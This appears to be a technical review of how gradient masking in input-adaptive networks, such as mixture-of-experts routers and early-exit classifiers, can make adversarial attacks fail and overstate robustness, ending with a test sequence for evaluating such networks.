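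The distance to the nearest boundary depends partly on how the router computes its scores. An ordinary router multiplies the input by a vector for each expert, so a long input vector enlarges all the scores. Yang and colleagues limit the influence of length, so the scores depend mainly on direction. They tested stability by adding random noise with standard deviation 0.02 to the router's inputs and counting how often the top expert stayed the same.

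An ordinary router made the same choice 97.4% of the time, and the new scoring rule raised this to 98.5%. The rule made a much larger difference in a router that first compressed its inputs to two dimensions, raising the rate from 67.3% to 98.5% and the average gap between the two highest scores from 0.01 to 0.18.

These measurements come from a language model and used random noise, which is a much milder test than an attack. Yang and colleagues also trained an image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.1% to 76.6%, but they didn't measure its routing stability or its accuracy under attack. More stable routing would leave fewer jumps that an attacker could reach, but the experts themselves might still be easy to fool.

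### Attacking the router and the experts separately

Zhang, Xu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of masking in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (February 2025). They trained classifiers with four experts and a simple router that ran one expert per image. The experts were ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and small vision transformers for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attack budgets were 8/255 and 2/255.

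They computed perturbations in three ways. The first attacked the whole classifier. The second attacked only the experts, with the routing weights fixed at their values for the clean image. The third attacked only the router, with the experts' outputs fixed in the same way. They then ran the complete classifier on each perturbed image. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for networks with ordinary training.

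| Dataset | Attack | Whole classifier | Experts only | Router only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (92.14 without attack) | PGD, 50 steps | 52.54 | 3.11 | 54.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 14.25 | 2.95 | 55.20 |
| TinyImageNet (82.05 without attack) | PGD, 50 steps | 34.53 | 29.21 | 59.00 |
| TinyImageNet | AutoAttack | 14.24 | 26.11 | 58.95 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. The CIFAR-10 results also show that PGD on the whole classifier failed badly. With the same budget, the attack on the experts alone fooled the complete classifier on nearly every image, so the true robust accuracy is at most 3.11%. An accuracy of 52.54% under PGD would also be remarkable for a network without adversarial training, since Xiao and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 fell to 0% with practically the same budget. Zhang and colleagues account for the failed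 attack by taking the lowest of the three figures as the classifier's robustness.

This is gradient masking, and the router is the likely cause, because the two attacks differ in whether the routing weights change with the perturbation. If the experts' own gradients had vanished, the attack on the experts alone should have failed too.

The router's effect on the attack is less clear. The successful attack had no information about the gates, so it could find errors without a gate term. PGD on the whole classifier may have failed because the image kept switching between experts, leaving each gradient out of date after the next step. The derivative of the routing weights might also have misdirected the attack. A simple control would recompute the routing at every step but treat the routing weights as constants in the backward pass. If accuracy then fell to about 3%, the weights' derivative would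 be the cause. If it stayed near 50%, switching would be the better explanation.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the hard choice by replacing it with a weighted average of all four experts. They computed perturbations on this smooth version and tried them on the real classifier. Accuracy was 46.02%, compared with 52.54% under PGD on the whole classifier. This drop of 6.5 points is only a small part of the 49.4-point gap between PGD on the whole classifier and PGD on the experts.

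That does not prove that the hard choice contributes so little. If the router gives one expert nearly all the weight, the average changes almost as abruptly as the hard choice, just as a soft gate does when λ is too high. Raising τ would spread the weight more evenly, so trying several values would test for this. An attack can also make the average wrong while the one expert that runs is still right.

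The figures for the router also need some caution. An attack on the router alone relies entirely on the gate's signal, which a hard choice can remove, so its gradient may be poor. AutoAttack did no better even though it includes the gradient-free Square Attack, which is some evidence that rerouting alone does not fool the network on most images. But an attack on the router alone can succeed only if another expert would misclassify the clean image, so its success rate depends on how much the experts disagree as well as how easily the router changes its choice.

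### Experts with adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues encountered a different routing problem when they applied adversarial training to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Between epochs 80 and 90, accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points on clean images and by more than 10 under attack. They attribute this to the router, which sent perturbed images to experts that training had left weak. To fix this, their method, RT-ER, also trains the second-choice expert to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed images. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD.

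| Training | No attack | Whole classifier | Smooth version | Experts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.14 | 52.54 | 46.02 | 3.11 |
| Adversarial | 79.08 | 53.74 | 51.03 | 73.85 |
| RT-ER | 77.81 | 69.09 | 68.96 | 75.71 |

After adversarial training, attacking the experts alone is the weaker method. This may be because the perturbation makes the router switch to another expert, on which the attack does not work. Experts with ordinary training may share so many weaknesses that such a switch hardly matters. The smooth attack lowers accuracy by only 2.7 points after adversarial training and by 0.1 points with RT-ER, so this test gives little sign that the ordinary gradient misses a harmful choice of expert.

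AutoAttack reduced RT-ER's accuracy to 54.36%, about 15 points below the PGD figure, although the version in that test was also slightly less accurate on clean images. The accuracy of AdvMoE, an earlier method that trains the router and the experts alternately, fell from 58.67% under PGD to 44.17% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the comparison with deep equilibrium models lost only about 5 points between the two attacks, so PGD seems to overestimate the robustness of these mixtures more than that of an ordinary network. Without separate results for each attack in AutoAttack, it is impossible to tell whether the router is responsible.

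In *Robust Experts* (September 2025), Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues replaced residual blocks or single convolutions in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with layers of experts, and tested the networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The experts improved robustness to PGD and AutoPGD little or not at all with ordinary training, but there was a clear gain with adversarial training. The best adversarially trained versions ran two experts per image and used a training penalty that kept all the experts in use.

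With another common penalty, the switch loss, the router still sent most images to very few experts. Pavlitska and colleagues then turned the router off and sent every image to one fixed expert. In the networks with 4 and 16 experts, some fixed experts kept about 25% accuracy under 20-step PGD. This was up to 7.5 points more than the ordinary ResNet-18, and also more than the same network with its router on. On clean images, the router usually did better than any single expert.

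Turning off the router raised the measured accuracy for these experts, which suggests that the router was sending attacked images to weaker experts. If it had mainly been hiding errors from PGD, the accuracy should have fallen. Masking could still have hidden some errors in the routed network, but its effect was smaller than the harm from poor routing. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that the robust experts benefited from concentrated training. A gradient-free attack on the fixed experts would test whether their own gradients are reliable.

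Among these mixtures, there is strong evidence that routing masks gradients only in Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, whose experts are also fragile. In the adversarially trained mixtures, the evidence better supports weak experts as the explanation for the errors that attacks find. The question remains open for V-MoE because Puigcerver and colleagues did not try an attack that could find a harmful change of experts when the ordinary gradient does not indicate one.

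## Early exits: when the network chooses which classifier answers

An early-exit network has classifiers at several depths and answers with the first one that is confident enough. A perturbation can fool one classifier and still leave the network's answer correct, because it also changes which classifier answers. A tester who attacks a single exit can therefore badly overestimate the network's robustness. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a network that kept 42.74% accuracy under an attack on its final exit but only 5.58% under an attack on its second. Testers can avoid this mistake fairly easily by attacking every exit, because a network has only a few.

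### The exit rule and its gradient

Let $F_i(x)$ be the class probabilities at exit i, and let the confidence $C_i(x)$ be the highest of them. Haque and Yang (2023), in *Dynamic Neural Network is All You Need*, write the rule as

$$f(x) = F_i(x) \quad \text{if } C_i(x) \geq \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is a threshold and i is the first exit that reaches it. If no earlier exit does, the last one answers. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, still describe this as the typical rule. Hu and colleagues' networks use entropy instead, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. A third rule, which *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes, counts how many exits in a row predict the same class.

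Backpropagation from the answer reaches only the exit that produced it and the layers leading to that exit. Later exits did not run. Earlier exits ran, but they affected the answer only by failing a comparison, which has a derivative of zero.

The rule also interferes with an attack on the exit that answers. As the attack gradually changes the input, the correct class has to tie with a wrong one before the classifier's label changes, and at a tie neither can have a probability above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.9, the exit stops answering long before that point.

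Suppose that exit 1 assigns the correct class a probability of 95%. An attack lowers this to 88%, which is below the confidence threshold, so the network goes on to exit 2, which assigns the correct class 99%. If the attack keeps targeting exit 1, that exit may end up assigning 60% to a wrong class. This is also below the threshold, so exit 2 still gives the answer, which is correct. If the attack instead targets whichever exit answers, it switches to exit 2 and no longer targets exit 1, which may become confident in the correct class again.

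An entropy threshold has the same effect if it is low enough. When two classes tie for the highest probability, the entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. In one of Hu and colleagues' networks, the first three exits have thresholds between 0.32 and 0.39, so as the input changes gradually, each must stop answering before its label changes. The next three have thresholds between 0.83 and 1.35 and can keep answering while the label changes.

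### Covering every exit

Changing the exit matters little if the same perturbation fools every exit. *NEO-KD* (2023) measures how often attacks transfer between exits on CIFAR-100. It uses adversarially trained networks with seven exits and images that every exit classified correctly. In the network without the paper's own defence, 50-step PGD on one exit fooled that exit on 73% to 82% of images, but fooled the other exits on only 23.68% on average. Attacks transferred least between exits that were far apart. An attack on the last exit fooled the one before it on 35.59% of images and the first exit on 16.38%.

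Hu and colleagues describe three forms of attack. A single attack raises the loss at one chosen exit. An average attack raises the mean loss over all N exits:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} L\big( F_j(x + \delta), y \big)$$

A max-average attack runs a single attack on every exit, then keeps the perturbation that gives the highest mean loss.

None of the three needs a gate term, because a perturbation that fools every exit makes the network wrong whichever one answers. But an attacker only needs one exit to be confidently wrong while all the earlier ones stay below their thresholds. A high mean loss also doesn't guarantee that every exit is wrong, because a very large loss at one exit can outweigh a small loss at another that is still right. *NEO-KD* reports that attacks on later exits usually raise the total loss more, so the average and max-average attacks concentrate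 on those exits.

Even so, the average attack is much stronger than an attack on the final exit. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) tested a 14-exit version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 29% when the attack targeted the final exit and 10% when it targeted the average. After adversarial training with standard PGD, the figures were 38% and 23%. Adversarial training with the average attack almost closed the gap, giving 36% and 35%.

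An attacker could be more precise by targeting each exit in turn. Each attack would make the target exit confidently wrong and lower the earlier exits' confidence below their thresholds, so that the target exit answers. Confidence is differentiable, so this does not require a soft gate. Seven exits require only seven such attacks, whereas SkipNet's 53 gates allow 2⁵³ combinations.

### The claim of a triple win

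Hu and colleagues argue that early exits can improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. They added six early exits to ResNet-38 and trained it on CIFAR-10 in four ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The column headings name the attack they used in training.

| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Final exit | Average | Max-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
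| None | 92.43 | 83.74 | 82.42 | 83.79 |
| First exit | 0.12 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| Second exit | 0.01 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
| Final exit | 0.13 | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average | 0.01 | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Max-average | 0.01 | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |

With ordinary training, the choice of exit gave no protection, even against an attack on the final exit alone. Training against attacks on the final exit produced a network that looked about as robust as the static ResNet-38, which kept 42.29% accuracy after adversarial training. But its early exits were fragile and could return wrong answers for attacked images. The gradient at the final exit contains no information about those early classifiers, but attacks aimed directly at them easily found the errors.

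The claim of a triple win is based on the network in the last column. Its lowest accuracy under any of nine attacks was 43.32%, 1.03 percentage points above the static network's, and it used 27% less computation. For MobileNetV2, the same method gave a lowest accuracy of 46.99%, compared with 46.92% for the static network, and used 30% less computation.

These attacks account for a change of exit only indirectly. Each targets one exit or the mean of all exits, and none uses the thresholds to choose its target. Hu and colleagues, like Wang, report the lowest accuracy under any one attack instead of counting every image that at least one attack succeeds on. The advantage is 103 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images for ResNet-38 and seven for MobileNetV2. If the other attacks succeeded on that many images that the strongest one missed, the advantage would disappear.

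In one respect the comparison disadvantages the early-exit networks, because Hu and colleagues tested them against several attacks (nine for ResNet-38 and five for MobileNetV2) and the static networks against only one. A better attack might lower the static figures too. But under FGSM the early-exit ResNet-38 did no better than the static one, with 51.05% against 51.11%. The results are good evidence that early exits can save computation with little loss of robustness to these attacks, but weak evidence that they add robustness.

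### Why AutoAttack can look weaker than PGD

An attack also needs the right test of success. *NEO-KD* proposes a defence that trains the exits to make different errors. On CIFAR-100, the paper reports a mean accuracy over the seven exits of 22.82% under 100-step PGD and 39.35% under AutoAttack. Without the defence, the figures were 18.05% and 37.98%. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, so it should not be so much weaker in either case.

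The likely cause is that this version of AutoAttack counted an image as adversarial only if it fooled all seven exits. If an image fooled only six, AutoAttack would have treated the attack as failed and returned the original image. PGD kept its perturbation even if it fooled only some exits. The C&W test used the same criterion as AutoAttack. For the defended network, the two gave exactly the same accuracy at every exit, which suggests an error in one of the two sets of results. For a network that chooses its exit, an attack should count as successful whenever the exit that answers is wrong.

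### Attacks computed on the static network

Haque and Yang compared static and early-exit versions of VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In black-box tests, they ran FGSM or PGD on surrogate models trained on the target's answers. On average, attacks transferred better from early-exit surrogates to static targets than from static surrogates to early-exit targets. Early-exit surrogates also saved time, because more than 70% of the PGD perturbations came from the first three exits.

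They attribute the difference to an early exit using fewer parameters. Architecture is another possible cause, because they mostly paired different designs. For example, they attacked an early-exit VGG-16 from a static ResNet-56, then reversed the roles. Only the MobileNet pair used the same design.

For the white-box tests, Haque and Yang attacked the final output of the static network, then checked how the early exits labeled the perturbed images. The first exit's label changed for more than 77% of the adversarial examples in every combination of network and dataset. An attacker who ignored the exits would therefore usually fool the first one too.

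This does not test for gradient masking, because the attack never dealt with the choice of exit. A direct test would attack the early-exit network itself and compare the result with the attack on the static one. But the high rate suggests that the choice of exit gives little protection to these networks, which had no adversarial training. In *NEO-KD*'s adversarially trained network, at most about a fifth of the images that fooled the last exit also fooled the first. A tester therefore has more reason to attack every exit when the network has been adversarially trained.

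Haque and Yang also conclude that placing the first exit very early makes it more robust. In VGG-16, the first exit comes after the second layer, and it withstood more than 45% of the black-box perturbations on CIFAR-10. But those perturbations targeted the output of another network, and Hu and colleagues' results show how fragile an early exit can be when an attack targets it directly.

Haque and Yang's Early Attack looks for a perturbation that changes the label at every early exit but keeps the final label. It succeeded on 81% to 97% of images in four of the six combinations, but on only 35% for VGG-16 and 11% for MobileNet on CIFAR-10. A tester who checks only the final exit would miss all of these changes. However, the success rate counts changed labels even when the network doesn't use them as its answer. If the early exits give wrong labels with low confidence, the network goes on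 to the final exit and answers correctly.

### Attacks that force more computation

Slowdown attacks, which waste computation by opening gates, work on early exits as well as on layer-skipping networks. *ILFO* (Haque et al., 2020) introduced the first slowdown attack on input-adaptive networks. It used intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input would consume, and restored up to 100% of the computation the networks had saved.

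For early exits, the attack has to make every classifier unsure. Hong and colleagues' attack, DeepSloth, does this by minimising

$$\sum_{i<K} L\big( F_i(x + \delta), \bar{y} \big)$$

where K is the number of exits and $\bar{y}$ gives every class the same probability. They measure the result as efficacy, which is near 1 if most images leave very early and 0 if none leave early. On their VGG-16 network with ordinary training, DeepSloth reduced efficacy from 0.77 to 0.01. PGD on the average of the exits raised it to 0.85, because it made the early exits confidently wrong.

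An attacker can also control the exit and the label separately. When DeepSloth was modified to push images towards the correct class, accuracy was 81% and efficacy 0.02. When it pushed them towards a wrong class, accuracy was 4% and efficacy 0.01. Adversarial training with PGD helped only partly. It lowered efficacy on clean images to 0.61, and DeepSloth reduced it further to 0.33.

These attacks succeed because the gates' scores have ordinary derivatives, but the derivatives need some correction. Pan, Zheng and colleagues, in *GradAuto* (2022), found two faults when they tried to open the gates of layer-skipping networks. The size of the gradient jumped when a gate switched, and steps that opened one gate often closed another. They fixed the first fault by dividing the gradient by its length. For the second, let $g_C$ be the direction that raises the scores of closed gates and $g_F$ the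 direction that raises those of open ones. If the two conflict, the attack follows

$$g'_C = g_C - \frac{\langle g_C, g_F \rangle}{\| g_F \|^2} \, g_F$$

which removes the part of the step that would lower the open gates' scores.

On the version of SkipNet that was hardest to attack, ILFO restored 46.9% of the saved computation. Correcting the gradient's direction raised this to 52.3%, correcting its size to 86.9%, and correcting both to 88.9%. FGSM and PGD ignore the gradient's overall size, so correcting it would change little for them, and the conflict between gates would remain.

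*GradMDM* keeps the correction for direction and prioritizes gates that are already close to opening. It also tested an early-exit network, where it restored 98.0% of the saved computation, compared with 83.7% for ILFO. ILFO, the older attack, had therefore already restored most of the computation that an attack using the gates' gradients could restore on that network.

A slowdown attack tries to open every gate, so it has to account only for how each gate's score responds to the input. An attack on accuracy must also account for the effect of running each unit, because that effect determines which gates are worth changing. Success at slowing a network therefore does not show that an attack on accuracy can use the gates equally well.

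Language models with early exits are vulnerable too. *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SAME, an attack guided by the predictions at all exits, which removed 80% of the efficiency gain on average. Some of these models exit when several classifiers in a row agree. That rule compares labels, so it has no useful derivative, and SAME instead includes an objective that makes neighbouring exits disagree.

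Chen and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on accuracy barely slowed the models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a study in which such attacks did slow BERT, a language model, as a side effect. How an attack on accuracy affects the choice of exit may therefore depend on the model and the attack.

Attacks on exits can also compromise privacy. In October 2026, Tian and colleagues showed that a dishonest cloud provider can train a network to send images with a chosen property, such as the age group of the person shown, to a particular exit. The response time then reveals the property, while accuracy on the network's normal task falls by less than 1.3%. In 2025 and 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether the choice of exit hides errors from attacks that aim to reduce accuracy.

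## Telling masked gradients from real robustness

A failed attack produces the same accuracy figure whether the network is robust or its gradients are masked. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, each a result that should not occur if the attack works properly. If one appears, a better attack probably exists. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence against masking, and they caution that the signs "may not perfectly characterize all cases". For example, an attack without a gate term can behave normally on a gated network and still miss harmful inputs.

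### Five warning signs

An attack with many steps should do at least as well as a one-step attack. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck. A gate can cause this when the gradients on both sides of its boundary point towards the boundary. Short steps then go back and forth across it, while one long step passes over it. But a gate can also mislead both attacks equally, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, and then this sign does not appear. It was also missing from Chu and colleagues' neural ODE, where PGD did slightly better than FGSM despite other evidence of masking.

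A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of masked gradients. For example, black-box SPSA did far more damage than white-box PGD to Huang and colleagues' SOBlock with an adaptive solver. But a gradient-free attack can detect a gate only if at least one of its trial inputs lies across the gate's boundary, so SPSA with very small shifts misses the gate too. The sign is also absent when the black-box attack is weak for unrelated reasons, as the transfer attack on k-Winners-Take-All was.

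With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every input, because it could turn any image into plain grey. Failure is therefore a sign of masked gradients. C&W, which has no fixed budget, failed on some handwritten digits when Carrara and colleagues loosened their solver's tolerance. But many networks with masked gradients pass this test. In the one-dimensional example, an attack without a budget keeps moving right and succeeds once x exceeds 1, but it never finds the much closer misclassified inputs on the left.

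If random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, that is a sign of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. This test would immediately expose the gate in the one-dimensional example, but random changes almost never flip a gate that depends on the average of a whole image.

Even random changes that flip many gates may do little harm. On the ScanNet indoor scans, random movements of up to 1 cm barely lowered the network's score, although the gate-aware gradient did severe damage within the same limit. A search along a few well-chosen directions is more likely to find a harmful change. For SkipNet, a tester could move the image up and down the gradient of each of the 53 gate scores, which gives only 106 directions to try.

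Finally, a much larger budget should produce a much higher success rate. SkipNet failed this check on ImageNet under a single-step attack, but so did the static ResNet-101, so the failure did not identify the gates as the cause. On ScanNet, the score under the ordinary attack fell steadily as the budget grew, as it would under an effective attack. The network with the largest measured gate effect therefore showed neither of the two signs of masked gradients that Tao and colleagues' results allow us to check.

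### Masking as a matter of degree

These signs give mostly yes-or-no answers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* instead proposes five continuous measures and tests them on 25 CIFAR-10 networks, 22 of them with some kind of defence. Two worked best. The first is the average cosine similarity between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce for the same image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \cos\big( \text{FGSM}(x, y), \, \text{PGD}(x, y) \big) \big]$$

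A low value means that the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to where a longer attack ends up. The second, PGD collinearity, compares the perturbation after each PGD step with the one after the next:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[ \frac{1}{I-1} \sum_{i=1}^{I-1} \cos\big( p^{(i)}, \, p^{(i+1)} \big) \Big]$$

Here p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the perturbation after step i and I is the number of steps. A low value means the attack keeps changing direction.

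The table shows five of the networks. The middle columns give accuracy in per cent with a budget of 8/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Trained on PGD examples (8/255) | 35.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Trained on FGSM examples (16/255) | 77.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
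| Gradient clipping in training | 54.0 | 11.5 | 41.0 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Masked gradients may produce few of the warning signs, as in Feature Scatter, a published defence. PGD beats FGSM, SPSA beats PGD by at most half a point, and PGD with an unlimited budget reduces accuracy to 0%. Yet AutoAttack finds errors on another 28.5% of the images. Doubling the budget gives the remaining clue, because it lowers Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD by only six points, to 61.5%, but lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 29.5% to 8%.

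The two measures do better. The paper classes six of the 22 defended networks as masked, and all six have an FGSM–PGD similarity below 0.49, while the other 16 score at least 0.58. Collinearity separates the same two groups. The agreement is partly circular, because the paper identifies masked networks largely by a big difference between FGSM and stronger attacks, and FGSM–PGD similarity measures nearly the same thing. The manuscript also contains drafting notes, so its exact figures warrant some caution.

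Undefended networks score as low as masked ones, so a low score means only that the loss surface is irregular. It is a reason to suspect masking only if the network also appears robust. Scores also depend on the architecture, so a tester first needs a reference score from a robust network of the same design.

A high score can be just as misleading for a gated network. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM and every step of PGD move right, so both measures equal 1, the best possible value. A third measure, linearisation error, compares the output with a straight-line prediction from the gradient. It can detect the gate if the tester looks in the right direction. For the margin, the error is zero at x = 0.5, but at x = 0.1 the prediction is 0.9 and the true margin is −0.1.

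The earlier formula for the change along a path suggests a more specific measure. For an attack that visits the points $x_0, \ldots, x_T$, let

$$R = L(x_T) - L(x_0) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(x_t) \cdot (x_{t+1} - x_t)$$

As the tester divides the same path into shorter steps, the error from ordinary curvature disappears and R approaches the sum of the jumps. Computed from the margin instead of the loss, R is 0 on the path from 0.3 to 0.5 and −1 on the path from 0.3 to 0.1. The tester has to compute R along the paths of several attacks, because R can be misleadingly close to 0 for an attack that never reaches an important gate.

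### Two networks without gates

Gradient attacks can also fail badly on networks that run the same layers for every input. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a denoising front end before an ordinary image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the front end on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, at a very low learning rate. The front end is fully differentiable and has a shortcut that passes the image around the denoising layers, which usually makes gradients more useful.

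The table gives accuracy in per cent, measured on 500 images for each CIFAR dataset and 200 for ImageNet. The budgets were 8/255 and 4/255. Without the front end, PGD reduced the same classifiers to between 0% and 1%.

| Classifier with front end | No attack | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | Square Attack | PGD with estimated slopes | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
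| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68 | 65 | 48 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |

The BPDA attack uses the classifier's own gradient and treats the front end as if it did nothing, which is nearly true. Its success shows that harmful inputs existed even though other gradient attacks missed them. The Square Attack results are also a clear sign of masking here. So is the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 when the gradient attacks had a budget of 1, which lets an attacker replace the entire image.

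Randomness can keep black-box attacks from revealing masked gradients. Boytsov and colleagues combined three networks with front ends and picked one at random for each prediction. When the classifiers were adversarially trained at a small budget, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks and the Square Attack together, but 18.2% under perturbations computed without the front ends. For a single network of this kind, the figures were 41.0% and 15.2%. The Square Attack would have revealed much of the problem in the single network but almost none of it in the random combination.

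In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues obtained a similar effect by changing only the training. Their classifier picks a label and receives a reward if the label is correct. Half the time it picks at random to keep exploring. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network kept 5.00% accuracy under 250-step PGD with ordinary training and 55.77% with reinforcement learning.

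That test limited the overall length of the perturbation (the ℓ2 rule) to 7, enough to change every colour value by about 32 brightness levels. Other attacks removed nearly all of the advantage:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7 | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35 | 15.76 |
| AutoAttack, after its first gradient attack | 15.42 | 16.71 |
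| AutoAttack, after all its gradient attacks | 13.58 | 13.73 |
| AutoAttack, after the Square Attack as well | 11.60 | 11.96 |

Perturbations computed on the ordinary network, with the ℓ2 budget of 7, reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%. Zou and colleagues accept that their training makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. Another warning sign of masked gradients is that, as the ℓ2 budget grew from 0.5 to 2, accuracy under PGD fell only from 71.17% to 69.05% with reinforcement learning, but from 53.86% to 17.59% with ordinary training.

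They attribute the failure of PGD to gradients that are small and keep changing direction. The changes of direction are plausible, since successive gradients in the reinforcement-learning network sometimes pointed in partly opposite directions. Small size alone should not matter, because this version of PGD rescales every gradient to the same length. The attack may also have had a fault unrelated to the training method, since an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy under it and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues credit the architecture, but accuracy this high for undefended networks at such a large budget is a reason to check the attack first. An easy check would be to divide the class scores by a constant, which repaired PGD in one of Croce and Hein's tests.

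Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more durable gain in robustness. Under AutoAttack, this network had 32.41% accuracy, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Some gradient masking evidently remained, since accuracy was 48.63% under direct PGD but only 22.56% under transferred perturbations.

If an input-adaptive network had such a front end or training, PGD would probably fail on it too, and a tester might wrongly attribute the failure to its gates. To show that the gates are responsible, the tester would need to compare versions of the network that differ only in their gates.

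### What AutoAttack checks

AutoAttack is the usual second test after PGD, but its standard version has no attack designed for gates. Since September 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for networks on which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, according to its original guide, which is reproduced in *AutoAttackFix*, an adaptation of the software (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

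One of these checks flags "dynamic" defences, which here means defences that run an optimisation while classifying an image, not networks that choose their computation per input. It detects them by looking for gradient computations during classification. SkipNet only compares scores with thresholds, so it would not trigger the warning. The entry rules of RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, would not exclude SkipNet either. They require networks to be deterministic, to have generally nonzero gradients and to run no optimisation loop. A network with hard gates can meet all three conditions even though its gradient has no gate term.

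In the guide's results, k-Winners-Take-All has 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, down from a reported 52.4%. AutoAttack therefore exposed most of the false robustness, but an attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero on another network with the same defence. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different architectures.

For random networks, such as those with random gates or solver settings, the guide recommends a version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step but leaves out the Square Attack, so testers lose the gradient-free check. Liu and colleagues also found that AutoAttack evaluates each perturbed image using a single random prediction. They evaluated each candidate 20 times and kept the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points against defences that clean images with a diffusion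 model.

### A test sequence for an adaptive network

The following tests separate the effect of the gates from other causes. They follow an ordinary PGD attack with random restarts and a check on the scale of the class scores.

1. **Freeze the gates.** Record each gate's value on the clean image, keep it fixed during PGD, and measure accuracy on the frozen network. Then try the same perturbations on the real network.
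2. **Soften the gates.** Replace them with soft gates at about six different slopes, and test every result on the real network. Repeat the attack with the soft gates treated as constants in the backward pass, to see whether any gain comes from the gate term or from smoothing.
3. **Attack a static copy.** Use the same weights but run every unit, after checking that this copy still classifies clean images well. Transfer the perturbations with the highest loss, including those that fail to fool the copy.
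4. **Run a gradient-free attack on the real network.** Use the Square Attack, and also estimate slopes from shifts large enough to cross gates.
5. **Report the worst result.** Count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, and list the accuracy under each attack separately.

The details of the attack vary with the network's design. For a neural ODE, freezing the gates means reusing the step lengths from the clean image. For a point-cloud network, it means keeping the set of occupied voxels fixed while leaving a differentiable path from the points to the features. An early-exit network needs an attack on each exit.

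If PGD also fails on the frozen network in the first test, changing gates cannot explain the failure, and the cause may be a front end, a badly scaled loss or real robustness. If PGD fools the frozen network, and the same perturbations fool the real network after the ordinary attack on it failed, then the gates were hindering the search. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 mixture of experts with ordinary training behaved this way.

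If the perturbations fool only the frozen network, a change in the gates restored the original answer. That change may provide real protection, or the attack may just need to account for it. The second and fourth tests help distinguish these cases. A static copy can also fail because its units may receive features they weren't trained on. In that case, a second substitute is useful, as in Wang's Mixed Surrogate Attack.

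Each attack should run until more computation no longer lowers accuracy. In *DIGN*, the noise-based defence from November 2026, accuracy under PGD without the filter was 74.90% when the attack averaged 5 gradients per step, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. Accuracy was still falling at the largest setting, so 68.67% is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. With the filter, accuracy fell by 0.82 points over the same range. This is better evidence that further averaging would not help the attack, though another kind of attack might still succeed.

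A static network in the comparison should face an equally thorough set of attacks, because each additional attack can only lower the worst-case accuracy.
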